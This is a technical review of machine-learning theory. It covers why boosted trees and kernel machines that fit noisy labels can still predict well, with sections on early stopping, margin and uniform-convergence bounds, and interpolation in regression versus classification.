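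The argument about leaves also holds only if each leaf contains many examples. In a tree that fits every label, a leaf may contain a single example, and if that example is mislabelled, the leaf's majority label is wrong. Mansour and colleagues assume that the booster trains on every possible case, so their result does not cover errors on new cases. The result shows that a convex loss need not lead to failure, but it does not explain why boosted trees that fit wrong labels sometimes predict well.

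Other boosters that build branching structures can provably tolerate random noise. Long and Servedio cite algorithms that sort the examples into bins, boost within each bin and merge some of the bins. On the data sets that defeat convex boosters, these algorithms reach perfect accuracy on the clean labels, at least for noise rates below one quarter. Because they divide the data, they probably work best with plenty of training examples.

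### Boosters that give up on hopeless examples

Another approach keeps the weighted vote but changes the loss. Freund's 1995 boost-by-majority algorithm fixes the number of rounds in advance and assumes that every base classifier has an edge of at least γ. The loss on an example is the probability that it will be misclassified in the end if each remaining base classifier is right on it with probability ½ + γ. The example's weight depends on how much the next vote would change that probability.

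Suppose γ is 0.1 and ten rounds remain. An example four votes behind can still recover, and the next vote changes its chance of ending up wrong by about 25 percentage points. For an example ten votes behind, the next vote changes that chance by only one point, because all ten remaining classifiers would have to be right for it to recover. An example 12 votes behind cannot recover, so its weight is zero. AdaBoost would give that example the largest weight of the three.

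Boost-by-majority is impractical because it gives every base classifier the same vote weight and requires the number of rounds in advance. BrownBoost removes both restrictions by taking the limit of infinitely many tiny steps. It keeps a clock that runs from 0 to 1, and in each round it solves two equations to find the vote weight and how far to advance the clock. As the clock approaches 1, BrownBoost reduces the weights of examples that are still far from being classified correctly. RobustBoost comes from a slightly different limit.

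Both algorithms need an error goal, which is the share of examples to give up on, and a margin goal for the rest. Cheamanunkul and colleagues found that the error goal matters a great deal. On the 21-feature data with 20% noise, both algorithms were wrong on 34% of the clean training labels when the error goal was 18%, and on none when it was 22%. The noise rate is usually unknown, so the researchers start the error goal at zero and raise it slightly whenever the algorithm gets stuck.

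With this adjustment, BrownBoost and RobustBoost did far better than AdaBoost on the harder version of the 21-feature data. LogitBoost did not, even though its loss grows more slowly than AdaBoost's. At 20% noise, both had 23% error on the true labels. At 30% noise, AdaBoost and LogitBoost stopped improving after about 50 rounds because of the flipped large-margin examples. BrownBoost and RobustBoost had greatly reduced the weights of those examples after 100 rounds and kept improving.

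The differences were smaller on real data. Cheamanunkul and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On satellite images with 1,126 training examples and 20% noise, the area was 0.966 for RobustBoost, 0.961 for BrownBoost and 0.946 for AdaBoost. With 4,504 examples and no added noise, AdaBoost did slightly better than BrownBoost, 0.983 against 0.977, because BrownBoost gives up on some examples whose labels are right.

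### Does it help to stop early?

A simpler remedy is to stop boosting before the vote fits the wrong labels. Peter Bartlett and Mikhail Traskin proved in 2007 that AdaBoost is consistent if the number of rounds grows slowly enough as the training set grows. Their result is compatible with the four-example construction, where stopping early is useless. Long and Servedio explain that consistency proofs of this kind typically assume that votes over the base class can make the loss as low as any function can. The two coordinates in their construction don't satisfy this assumption, since the best vote has a loss of 0.84 and the best function has a loss of 0.60.

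The consistency of boosting with early stopping also does not show that stopping is necessary, and for a time some evidence suggested that it was not. In *Margin Maximization as Lossless Maximal Compression*, Nikolaou, Reeve and Brown (2020) argued that a boosted vote with large margins keeps the information in its training data about the labels and discards the rest. In their experiments, continued boosting was associated with lower test error, and they concluded that early stopping does not improve gradient boosting.

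In November 2026 the first author withdrew that conclusion for noisy data. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, explains that the earlier experiments treated a data set as noiseless if no two identical cases had different labels. Almost any data set with detailed features passes this test, however many labels are wrong. The earlier measure of compression also gave nearly the same score to every classifier that fits all the labels, including the one-nearest-neighbour rule.

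The new study uses artificial data with a known Bayes classifier. Each example has one informative feature with eight values and 16 irrelevant binary features. The noise rate is 20% for half of the informative feature's values and 10% for the other half, so the Bayes error is 15%. Nikolaou ran gradient boosting with the exponential loss and trees of depth 6 for 200 rounds on 1,024 examples, and averaged the results over 30 training sets.

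With every step shrunk to a tenth of its usual size, the excess error was lowest at round 15, at 1.1 percentage points, and rose to 5.0 points by round 200. With full steps, it stayed between 5.8 and 6.5 points from round 5 onwards. Nikolaou reports that shrinkage and early stopping together cut the excess error about fivefold compared with the original setting. Neither change would have achieved this alone, because the error rose again when shrinkage was used without early stopping, and with full steps it was already high by round 5.

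The pattern was similar on four real data sets when 20% of the training labels were flipped and boosting used trees of depth 3 and small steps. The table gives the error on clean test labels.

| Data set | Lowest error, at rounds 10 to 20 | Error after 300 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer, "wdbc" | 10.1% | 14.4% |
| Breast cancer, "biopsy" | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| Orange juice purchases, "OJ" | 20.3% | 27.5% |
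| Insurance customers, "Caravan" | 41.3% | 43.0% |

Without added noise, the test error on the two breast cancer data sets fell as boosting continued, as the earlier paper had reported. These results show how much one could gain by stopping at the best round, but not how to find that round. Nikolaou chose it using the true error, which is unknown when training on real data. A rule based on noisy held-out labels might stop at a worse round.

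### Why the experiments disagree

Several of these experiments look less contradictory on a common scale, so the table shows how often each classifier disagreed with the Bayes classifier on new cases. The figures for Nikolaou are approximate conversions from the excess error in a run with 4,096 examples.

| Experiment | Base classifiers | Noise rate | Rounds | Boosting | Random forest | One-nearest-neighbour |
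| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wyner and colleagues, 20 features | trees with up to 256 leaves | 20% | 1,000 | 0.08% | 0.01% | about 20% |
| Wyner and colleagues, 2 features | trees with up to 256 leaves | 20% | 100 | 13% | 6% | 21% |
| Nikolaou, 17 features | trees of depth 6 | 15% | 100 | 9% | 0.7% | 18% |
| Cheamanunkul and colleagues, 21 features | single features | 20% | 200 | 23% | not tested | not tested |

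Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline, so both sides can be right. In all three experiments with trees, boosting did better than one-nearest-neighbour and worse than a random forest. AdaBoost looks robust when compared with one-nearest-neighbour, the comparison Wyner and colleagues stressed, and fragile when compared with bagging, as in Dietterich's work.

The base classifiers matter too. Larger trees can isolate a wrong label better than single features can, but not always well enough. A tree of depth 6 has at most 64 leaves, so with Nikolaou's features a typical leaf covers at least a 64th of all cases, and fitting one flipped label can change the prediction on many others. The trees in the 20-feature simulation were larger and split continuous features, so they could isolate much smaller regions. But that simulation also had ten times as many rounds and no signal to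 learn, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from the trees.

Nikolaou also measured how much the predictions depend on the particular training set. Two boosted classifiers trained on separate samples disagreed on 17% of new cases, while two forests disagreed on 1.4%. The boosted trees averaged out much less of the noise, even though both methods fitted nearly every training label.

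The effect of more rounds depends on whether the vote has already fitted the training labels. In Wyner and colleagues' simulations, the vote fitted every label within a few rounds, and further rounds lowered the error. With Nikolaou's small steps, the vote fitted the labels gradually, so stopping at round 15 avoided fitting much of the noise. More rounds can help a vote that has already fitted wrong labels, but this doesn't show that fitting them was a good idea.

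The studies also used different noise rates. On real data, Wyner and colleagues flipped at most 5% of the training labels, while Nikolaou flipped 20%. A small effect at 5% is consistent with a large one at 20%.

Finally, noisy test labels make the harm look smaller than it is. When a test label is wrong, a correct prediction counts as an error, and an incorrect one can count as correct. In the harder 21-feature test with 30% noise, AdaBoost's error was 15 percentage points higher than BrownBoost's on the true labels (24% against 9%), but only 5 points higher on the noisy ones (36% against 31%).

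## Can any bound of this kind explain kernel machines that fit noisy labels?

The effect of wrong labels on boosted trees depends on tree size, step size and the number of rounds. Kernel machines, which include support vector machines, are easier to study because a formula can give the trained classifier directly. They can also fit the training labels exactly. In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin and colleagues used kernel machines to argue that no existing bound explains how a method can fit noisy labels and still predict well.

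### The minimum-norm solution

A kernel K(x, z) measures how similar two cases are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖² / 2s²), equals 1 when the cases coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width s controls how fast it falls. The Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖ / s), has a sharp peak instead of a rounded one. From m training examples, a kernel machine builds the function

f(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + α₂K(x₂, x) + … + α_mK(x_m, x)

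and predicts the sign of f(x). Requiring f(xᵢ) = yᵢ at every training example gives m equations for the m coefficients, with exactly one solution if no two examples coincide. Infinitely many other functions in the kernel's function space fit the same labels, but this one has the smallest norm. The squared norm, ‖f‖², is the sum of αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i and j.

The norm is large when the function has to change quickly between similar cases. Suppose two examples have K = 0.99, which for a Gaussian kernel puts them about a seventh of a width apart. The smallest possible norm is about 1 if both have the label +1, and about 14 if one label flips.

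The norm also determines the margins. As with a support vector machine, the margin of an example is yf(x) divided by ‖f‖ and by the length of x in the kernel's space, which is 1 for both kernels. An exact interpolant has yf(x) = 1 at every training example, so every margin equals 1/‖f‖. In the two-example case, flipping one label cuts both margins from 1 to 0.07. The best defence of the 1998 bound, which accepts small margins on the mislabelled examples, doesn't help here because all the examples have the same margin. Margin bounds for linear classifiers depend on the ratio 1/(θ²m), which here equals ‖f‖²/m, so they are useful only if the squared norm is well below the number of examples.

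### Good predictions from noisy labels

Belkin and colleagues trained kernel machines on six real data sets of images, speech and text. Each pair of figures in the table gives the lowest test error from stopping early (after 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 passes through the data), followed by the test error of the exact interpolant.

| Data set | Gaussian kernel | Laplacian kernel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.21% / 1.24% | 1.57% / 1.57% |
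| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50.74% / 51.56% | 48.79% / 48.75% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 23.82% / 24.30% | 23.47% / 23.54% |
| TIMIT (speech sounds) | 36.56% / 36.61% | 36.50% / 36.51% |
| HINT-S (speech) | 13.10% / 13.67% | 12.67% / 12.65% |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 36.15% / 38.75% | 34.20% / 33.95% |

Even with the best stopping point chosen in hindsight, early stopping would have gained 2.6 percentage points on one data set and less than one point on the rest. This does not yet challenge margin theory, which can explain classifiers that fit every label if the labels contain little noise, so Belkin and colleagues added noise to the labels.

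The first artificial problem has 50 features. The first feature is centred on 0 for one class and on 10 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and the remaining 49 carry no information. Without noise, the classes are almost perfectly separable. Adding 1% label noise raised the norm more than tenfold, but the test error was 1%, the Bayes level. This was true both of machines that interpolated exactly and of machines trained only until they fitted every label. With 10% noise, both were slightly worse than the Bayes classifier.

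In the second artificial problem, the class centres are only two standard deviations apart, so the Bayes error is already 15.9%. Adding label noise hardly changed the norm. The real data followed the same pattern. On MNIST, where most digits are unmistakable, 1% noise raised the norm considerably. On TIMIT, where even the best methods of the time misclassified over 30% of sounds, 10% noise hardly changed it.

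Training on wrong labels adds little test error. The table compares kernel machines trained on 15,000 MNIST digits with and without 10% of the labels replaced at random. The corrupted test labels alone add about 9 points of error, so the last column gives the error that the classifier trained on clean labels would have on the corrupted test set.

| Method | Trained and tested on clean labels | Trained and tested on corrupted labels | Trained on clean, tested on corrupted |
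| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laplacian kernel | 2.4% | 11.4% | 11.2% |
| Gaussian kernel | 2.1% | 12.2% | 10.9% |
| One-nearest-neighbour | 4.6% | 21.2% | 13.1% |

Fitting the wrong labels raised the Laplacian machine's error by about 0.3 points, the Gaussian machine's by 1.3, and one-nearest-neighbour's by 8. Even with 80% of the labels replaced, the kernel machines did well above chance. At that noise level, guessing is wrong on 90% of digits, and the Bayes classifier is wrong on at least 72%.

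The Laplacian kernel machine fits noise much more easily than the Gaussian one. It needed 7 passes through MNIST to fit completely random labels and 4 to fit the true ones, while the Gaussian machine needed 873 and 20. Their test errors were still similar, so how quickly a method fits random labels is a poor guide to how well it predicts.

### How fast must the norm grow?

Belkin and colleagues also proved that noise forces the norm up. Their Theorem 1 concerns the Gaussian kernel and cases from a bounded region of d-dimensional space, with noisy labels in at least part of that region. Suppose that f fits every label with some fixed slack t, so that yf(x) > t at every training example. Then, with high probability,

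‖f‖ > A · exp(B · m^(1/d)),

where A and B are positive constants that do not depend on m. Without the slack condition, one could make the norm as small as one likes by multiplying f by a tiny number. The proof uses a generalisation bound in reverse. For simplicity, the outline assumes the same noise rate η everywhere.

1. *Measure the shortfall.* Let the loss on an example be the amount by which yf(x) falls short of t, or zero if it doesn't. A function that fits every label with slack t has zero loss on the training set. On new cases its average loss is at least 2ηt, because a value of f that suits the likelier label is penalised when the other label occurs.
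2. *Compare old and new cases.* Take all functions with norm at most R. By a standard theorem, with high probability each one's average loss on the training set is within C₁γ + C₂√(V/m) of its average loss on new cases. Here V is the fat-shattering dimension, a version of the VC dimension that counts only labellings the functions can produce with room γ to spare.
3. *Require enough richness.* If one of these functions fits every label with slack t, its two average losses differ by at least 2ηt. Choose γ small enough that C₁γ is below ηt. Then V must be at least a constant times m.
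4. *Use the kernel's smoothness.* Functions built from a Gaussian kernel are so smooth that V grows no faster than (ln(R/γ))^d. For this to keep pace with m, ln R has to grow like m^(1/d).

The theorem as published assumes the slack on only a fixed share of the examples, but its proof requires it on all of them. After rescaling, the theorem implies that any function of this kind that fits every noisy label has a minimum margin of at most a constant times exp(−B · m^(1/d)). With votes of simple classifiers, noise makes the margins shrink just fast enough to stop the bound from improving. With kernel machines, the margins eventually shrink faster, so a bound that depends on a power of the norm gets worse as data accumulate. Some bounds depend only on the logarithm of the norm, but Belkin and colleagues note that these contain an accuracy parameter like γ and do not apply to exact interpolation.

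The theorem guarantees little growth in the norm when there are many features. With d = 50, m^(1/d) is 1.15 for a thousand examples and 1.32 for a million. If B were 1, the guaranteed norm would grow by less than 20% over that range. With the 784 features of MNIST, m^(1/d) stays close to 1. For such data the measured norms are better evidence than the theoretical rate, although for exact interpolants they underestimate the true norms because the equations are hard to solve accurately.

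The norm of the interpolant tends to infinity even with clean labels, because the true labels jump from −1 to +1 at the boundary between the classes and every function in a Gaussian kernel's space is continuous. The theorem does not give the rate of growth.

### A narrow window for any bound

Belkin's more general argument in *Fit without fear* does not depend on norms. As noted earlier, when a classifier fits every noisy label, the complexity term alone must be at least as large as the Bayes error. With two classes, otherwise clean labels and a corruption level of q, that error is q/2. The term must also be below 1/2 for the bound to guarantee better accuracy than a coin toss.

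With q = 10%, the bound can lie between 5% and 50%, so its constants may be too large by a factor of up to 10. With q = 80%, the bound must lie between 40% and 50%, so its constants can be too large by a factor of at most 1.25. Typical bounds contain logarithms and large multipliers that rule out such precision. Belkin also doubts that the usual complexity measures could reflect the noise level as closely as the argument requires. A measure that processes the data more elaborately, for instance by cross-validation, might do so, but Belkin questions whether the result would be a useful bound.

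This argument is strong against existing bounds at high noise levels, but it does not prove that nobody can find the right constants. It is weak when only 1% of labels are replaced, because a bound could then be almost 100 times too large and still guarantee a lower error rate than random guessing.

### Bounds that cannot work

Most generalisation bounds rest on uniform convergence, meaning that training error is close to true error for every function in a class at once. A smaller class gives a tighter bound. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) made the class as small as possible by setting aside a collection of training sets with total probability at most δ and keeping only the functions that the algorithm learns from the rest.

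They then constructed a problem where even this class is too large. Each case has a few signal features, which equal 2u for one class and −2u for the other, where u is a vector of length 1/√m. It also has D noise features, each normally distributed with variance 32/D, where D is much larger than m. All the labels are correct. The algorithm takes one step of gradient descent from zero, which adds up the training cases, each multiplied by its label. The table shows how much each kind of feature contributes to yf(x).

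| Case | Signal features | Noise features | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New case | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise features negated | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier is right on nearly all new cases but misclassifies every training example once that example's noise features are negated. A training set with all its noise features negated is as likely as the original. If δ is at most 1/4, the bound cannot exclude enough training sets to remove at least one from every such pair, so the class includes a classifier that has almost no true error but misclassifies every example in a training set that was not excluded. The bound is therefore close to 100%.

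Margins do not help in this problem, even though its labels are clean. The weight vector is about 6√m long and each example is about √32 long, so the training margins θ are about 1.06/√m. This keeps 1/(θ²m) near 0.9 for any number of examples m.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network trained to separate two spheres of slightly different radius in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these points, although its error on ordinary new points fell steadily as the training set grew.

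Their theorem rules out two-sided bounds, which limit the gap between training and true error in both directions. They say that it would not apply to a one-sided bound, but that existing techniques bound both sides. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, point out that the bound fails in this example because a good classifier does badly on an unlucky sample. A guarantee of good predictions only has to rule out the reverse, a bad classifier that does well on its training data.

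Bartlett and Long's own theorem covers one-sided bounds too. It concerns linear regression, which predicts a number, with more features than examples. The least-norm interpolant is the linear function whose weight vector has the smallest Euclidean length among those that fit the training data exactly. The theorem covers any bound on this interpolant's excess squared error, however it is proved, that depends only on the learned function, the number of examples m and the confidence level. The bound must also hold for a broad class of well-behaved data sources and must not get much worse with more data. For some sources with normally distributed features, the true excess error then falls at least as fast as 1/√m, but for most sample sizes the bound has at least an even chance of exceeding a fixed constant.

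The proof compares two sources of data.

1. The first source never produces the same case twice, and the least-norm interpolant predicts well on it.
2. The second source contains only 2m cases, fixed in advance. About 1.39m draws from it, with repeats, cover about half of them, so the training set has about m distinct cases.
3. The interpolant does badly on the second source. The draws hit about 35% of the cases exactly once. At each of these the function copies one noisy value, and the next value there has fresh noise, so the expected squared error is twice the noise variance. The excess error is at least 35% of the noise variance, and more data from a source of this kind do not reduce it.
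4. Now merge the repeated cases in the second training set and average their values. This does not change the least-norm interpolant. The first source has its noise chosen so that its training sets follow exactly the same distribution as the merged ones. A bound computed from the learned function and the sample size therefore has to be large for both sources, although the function is bad on only one.

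### Comparing only functions that fit the data

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy wrote the first reply to Nagarajan and Kolter, *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2019). They agree that two-sided uniform convergence fails for the least-norm interpolant. Any class likely to contain the interpolant has a gap that cannot settle below 1.5 times the noise variance, while the interpolant's own gap can tend to the noise variance.

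One solution is to apply uniform convergence to a stand-in, the least-norm interpolant of the same training cases with the noise removed from their labels. The real interpolant's true error is the sum of the stand-in's error on the noisy training set, the stand-in's true error minus that training error, and the real interpolant's true error minus the stand-in's. Under suitable conditions on the features, the first term tends to the noise variance and the other two tend to zero.

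Uniform convergence accounts only for the second part. The third part contains the effect of fitting the noise, and Negrea and colleagues control it with an earlier, direct analysis of linear regression. The stand-in also exists only in the proof, because it can't be computed from noisy data alone.

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) answered Belkin more directly in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*. They quote a 2019 talk in which Belkin said of sufficiently tight uniform bounds that there was "no reason they should exist". They study a regression problem with a few informative features and a very large number of junk features, each with a tiny variance. Among all functions whose norm is no larger than the interpolant's, the largest gap between training and true error grows without limit.

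The result changes if we compare only those functions that also interpolate the training data exactly. The largest true error among them tends to the Bayes error, which here is the noise variance. For functions with up to α times the minimum norm, it tends to α² times the Bayes error, so allowing a norm 10% above the minimum raises this limit by at most 21%. Zhou and colleagues show that a low norm and exact interpolation are enough together, though neither is enough alone. Restricting the comparison to functions with zero training error is an old idea, and standard for data without noise.

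Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended this to linear regression with normally distributed features in general. With high probability, every function with norm at most B that interpolates the training data satisfies

true squared error ≤ (1 + a term that tends to zero) · B² · (average squared length of a case) / m.

For labels of ±1, the main term of this bound is the familiar ratio 1/(θ²m), with a constant that tends to 1. Let σ² be the noise variance. If the features include many more directions of small variance than there are examples, and the true function is not too large, the least-norm interpolant has a squared norm of about σ²m divided by the average squared length of an example. Substituting this for B² gives a bound of σ², the Bayes error.

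This answers Belkin's doubt about how a complexity measure could reflect the noise level. The norm of a function that reproduces the noise must grow in proportion to the noise, so if the noise variance quadruples, the squared norm and the bound quadruple too. Belkin and colleagues' own experiments had shown that 1% noise strongly affected the norm.

The result is compatible with both impossibility theorems. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, the problematic classifier misclassifies the negated training set, so a comparison restricted to functions that fit the training set excludes it. In Bartlett and Long's second source, some cases appear twice with different values, so no function can interpolate the training set and the restricted bound does not apply. Koehler and colleagues explain that Bartlett and Long's theorem covers only bounds that do not depend on the training error.

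Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, removed the requirement of exact interpolation. Leaving out small terms, their bound for a class with complexity R is

true squared error ≤ (√(training squared error) + R)².

An earlier result of the same kind had a hidden factor of 200,000 · (ln m)³, which a later result reduced to 1 for regression with normally distributed features. The factor matters because R² for a class that can fit the noise is about as large as σ² and does not shrink with more data. With a factor of 2, the bound would stay at twice the Bayes error no matter how much data there is.

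The formula also shows why it helps to compare only functions that fit the data. If σ² and R² are both 1, the bound on the true error is 1 for a function with zero training error, 2.25 for one with training error 0.25, and 4 for one with training error 1. The permitted gap between training and true error rises from 1 to 2 to 3. A bound that covers every function in the class has to allow for the largest gap, even though the smallest is enough for the interpolant.

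### What survives of Belkin's claim

As Belkin argued, existing bounds that depend on a power of the norm, or contain large constants, cannot explain kernel machines that fit very noisy labels. Two-sided uniform convergence over a fixed class fails even in some problems with clean labels. But *Fit without fear* also claims that the success of classifiers that fit noisy labels is incompatible with bounds on the gap between training and true error, whatever the complexity measure. Koehler and colleagues disproved this for linear regression with normally distributed features.

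Koehler and colleagues' formula may not explain the Gaussian kernel machines that started the argument. In a Gaussian kernel's space every case has length 1, so the bound would be ‖f‖²/m, which tends to infinity in any fixed number of dimensions by Belkin and colleagues' theorem. A more precise version of the bound leaves out the few directions in which the features vary most, which can make it much smaller. But its proof requires normally distributed features, and a Gaussian kernel's features are not normally distributed. Koehler and colleagues expect a similar bound to hold for other data, but they do not prove it.

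## Why does the margin argument not carry over to regression?

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra write that margin theory does not apply to regression, where the task is to predict a number rather than a class, or to functions that interpolate exactly. A margin measures how far an output lies beyond the classification threshold. Classification error ignores that distance, but squared error, the usual measure in regression, depends on it. The bound that Koehler and colleagues proved is on squared error.

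If the vote on an example labelled +1 is 0.6, it can fall by almost 0.6 before the prediction changes. The 1998 proof relies on this slack when it replaces the full vote with the vote of a small random sample of the base classifiers. Regression has no such slack, because when a prediction equals its target of 0.6, any change in either direction adds error.

Two functions that interpolate the training data exactly can differ greatly on new cases, but the gaps between their outputs and the training targets are all zero, so these gaps cannot distinguish the functions. If the labels are ±1, each function still has margins, as the kernel machines do, and they all equal one over the function's norm. Margin bounds for linear classifiers therefore still hold but depend only on the norm, so Belkin, Hsu and Mitra's statement is slightly too strong for classification.

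### Bounds based on total weight

The polling argument does carry over to regression. Suppose the base functions output numbers between −1 and 1, and f is a weighted average of them. A random poll of N members has an expected squared error at most 1/N higher than f's, whatever the target. If the absolute values of the weights sum to K, the increase is at most K²/N, so a larger total weight requires a larger poll. K corresponds to 1/θ, because a combination with total weight K that outputs ±1 has margins of 1/K once its weights are scaled to sum to one.

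In *Agnostic Learning and Single Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (1996), Lee used this idea, in work with Peter Bartlett and Robert Williamson, to bound the number of examples needed to get within ε of the lowest squared error that any combination of total weight K can achieve. Apart from a logarithmic factor, that number is at most proportional to C⁴d/ε², where d is a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions and C is the largest of 1, K and the size of the targets. As Schapire and colleagues point out, the result is analogous to theirs, since it depends on the total weight and not on the number of terms. The constants are large, and with C = 1, d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives more than 50 million examples.

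If the targets contain noise of variance σ², no function can have an expected squared error below σ² on new cases. Any upper bound on an interpolant's error must therefore be at least σ², as with noisy labels.

Lee's proof compares every function in the class with the best one. An interpolant's training error is about σ² lower than the best function's, but its expected error on new cases cannot be lower. The proof can therefore guarantee an ε far below σ² only if the weight limit is tight enough to make it very unlikely that any function in the class fits the noise in the training data.

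A bound for interpolants is useful only if it is lower than the error of a trivial rule, such as always predicting the average target. That rule's error is the noise variance σ² plus the variance of the true function. If these two variances are equal, a useful bound can exceed the interpolant's true error by a factor of at most two. Koehler and colleagues' bound is tight enough, but bounds with constants in the thousands are not.

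### Boosting for regression

In *Greedy function approximation*, Friedman (2001) extended boosting to regression by treating it as steepest descent on a chosen loss. Each round fits a base function, usually a small tree, to the direction in which the loss falls fastest. For squared error, this direction is the list of residuals, the differences between the targets and the current predictions. For absolute error, it is only the signs of the residuals, so an extreme target has no more influence than any other.

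The squared-error version is called L2 boosting. It fits the base learner to the targets, computes the residuals, fits the learner to those, adds the new fit to the old one, and repeats. Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Boosting with the L2-Loss*, worked out what happens when the learner is linear, like a smoothing spline, which draws a smooth curve through the data. Such a learner splits the data into patterns, from smooth to wiggly, and captures a fixed share λ of each. After k fits, it has captured a share 1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ of the pattern, signal and noise alike. If the signal in a pattern has size μ, the squared error there is

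μ²(1 − λ)²ᵏ + σ²(1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ)².

The first term is the signal not yet fitted, and the second is the noise already fitted. The table compares a smooth pattern (λ = 0.5) with a wiggly one (λ = 0.01).

| Fits | Share of smooth pattern captured | Share of wiggly pattern captured | Error from noise in wiggly pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% | 0.01σ² |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 0.40σ² |
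| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 1.00σ² |

If the signal is smooth, ten fits are nearly ideal, and further rounds mostly add noise. The noise grows slowly, and eventually each round adds less than the one before. Bühlmann and Yu offer this as a partial explanation of why boosting resists overfitting, and it does not involve margins. In one of their simulations, with 100 examples and σ² = 2, the learner was so flexible that boosting only made it worse, but after 761 rounds the error was 1.09, still well below its limit of 2.

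Taking small steps means multiplying each fit by a factor ν, which replaces λ with νλ. With ν = 0.1, the wiggly pattern above would take about ten times as many rounds to fit. But if a linear learner captures some of every pattern, any positive ν up to 1 eventually leads to the same exact fit. Small steps delay overfitting and offer a finer choice of stopping points, but the user still has to choose one. *Boosting for high-dimensional linear models* recommends small steps and early stopping, and *High-Dimensional L2Boosting* (2016) warns that stopping too late, or not at all, leads to overfitting.

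This advice seems to conflict with Mease and Wyner's simulations, in which AdaBoost did well without early stopping. Bühlmann and Hothorn reply in their *Rejoinder* (2008) that those simulations concern two-class problems, where continuing to boost gained only about 1 to 2%. They write that in other applications the loss from not stopping early "can be huge".

Bühlmann and Yu's limit of σ² measures the error relative to the true function at the training inputs. Every interpolant has this error there, because its output is the true value plus that example's noise. The limit does not describe the error between the training inputs, where some interpolating nearest-neighbour rules converge to the true function as the amount of data grows.

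Experiments also show that an exact fit need not ruin squared error. In the kernel experiments of Belkin, Ma and Mandal, exact interpolants had squared error on test data at or near the lowest observed, and early stopping helped little or not at all. The targets were class labels, so the experiments did not test the prediction of quantities such as prices. Belkin, Ma and Mandal add that margins might explain the success of machines trained only until they fit every label, but that these machines perform about the same as exact interpolants. This similarity suggests a common cause other than the margin distribution, although it does not identify one.

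### The right sign but the wrong size

Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, showed that the same method can succeed at classification and fail at regression. Their linear model has far more features than training examples, and a single feature determines the true output, which has mean zero and variance 1. The training data give this output without noise for regression, but only its sign, which may be flipped, for classification. In both tasks, the method chooses the minimum-norm function that fits the training data exactly.

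A simplified version of the problem, with waves as features, shows why the argument fails. Suppose the true function is a cosine wave observed at evenly spaced points, and 9,000 higher-frequency waves have exactly the same values at those points. The norm penalises the true wave less than the others, counting its squared weight only a thousandth as much.

1. Putting a weight of 1 on the true wave fits the data, with a squared norm of 0.001.
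2. Putting 0.1 on the true wave and 0.0001 on each of the others also fits the data, because the weights still add up to 1. The squared norm is only 0.0001, the smallest possible.
3. At new points, the waves no longer coincide. The 9,000 small contributions mostly cancel, leaving a disturbance with a standard deviation of about 0.009 if each wave has variance 1.

The result is roughly a tenth of the true wave plus a much smaller disturbance, so its sign is nearly always right but its size is about ten times too small.

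Muthukumar and colleagues call the remaining share of the true signal its survival, S. Contamination, C, is the standard deviation of what the irrelevant features add to the prediction on a new case. With normally distributed features,

squared error = (1 − S)² + C²

classification error = ½ − (1/π)·arctan(S/C).

Both formulas measure error against the true output, without label noise. The table applies them to four cases.

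| Survival | Contamination | Squared error | Classification error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 3.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 3.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 3.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 46.8% |

The function in the third row classifies as well as the one in the first row, but it is almost useless for regression, because predicting zero for every case has a squared error of 1. Classification depends only on the ratio of survival to contamination, while accurate regression requires survival near 1 and contamination near 0. Multiplying the third function by 100 would fix its squared error, but the function would no longer fit the training data.

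Muthukumar and colleagues proved that these cases arise as the number of examples, n, grows. In one version of their model, n^0.5 of the n^1.5 features have a larger variance than the rest, and together they hold a share n^(−q) of the total variance. The true feature is one of these high-variance features.

| Value of q | Squared error tends to | Classification error tends to |
| --- | --- | --- |
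| Below 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 0.5 and 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Between 0.75 and 1 | 1 | 50% |

With 10,000 examples, there would be a million features, 100 of them favoured. At the two boundaries in the table, the favoured features would have about 100 times and 10 times the variance of the others, although the change across each boundary is gradual for any finite training set.

The regression fails even though the training numbers contain no noise, because the method spreads the signal over too many irrelevant features. Label noise doesn't change the limits for classification either, as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. Flipping 20% of them multiplies the survival by 0.6, but the ratio of survival to contamination still grows.

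### Margins in the same model

With enough features, the maximum-margin classifier in this model is the minimum-norm interpolant of the labels. For 100 examples and features of equal variance, about 4,700 features are enough for this to hold with a probability of at least 98%. Every training example then has the same margin, so the whole margin distribution gives a bound no more information than the minimum margin does.

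Muthukumar and colleagues compared a standard margin bound from 2002 with the actual classification error, using 32 training examples and an increasing number of features. The error rose with more features when the features were independent with equal variance, but fell when every feature was a noisy copy of the same underlying number. The margin grew in both cases, and the bound stayed above 100%.

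The bound hardly changes because the examples get longer as the margin grows. For independent features, as in Chatterji and Long's setting, the margin stays at about 1/√n times the examples' length. The main term of the bound is 4/√n divided by that fraction, or about 400%, regardless of the number of features. These are small artificial problems, and Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge that some other notion of margin might still be informative.

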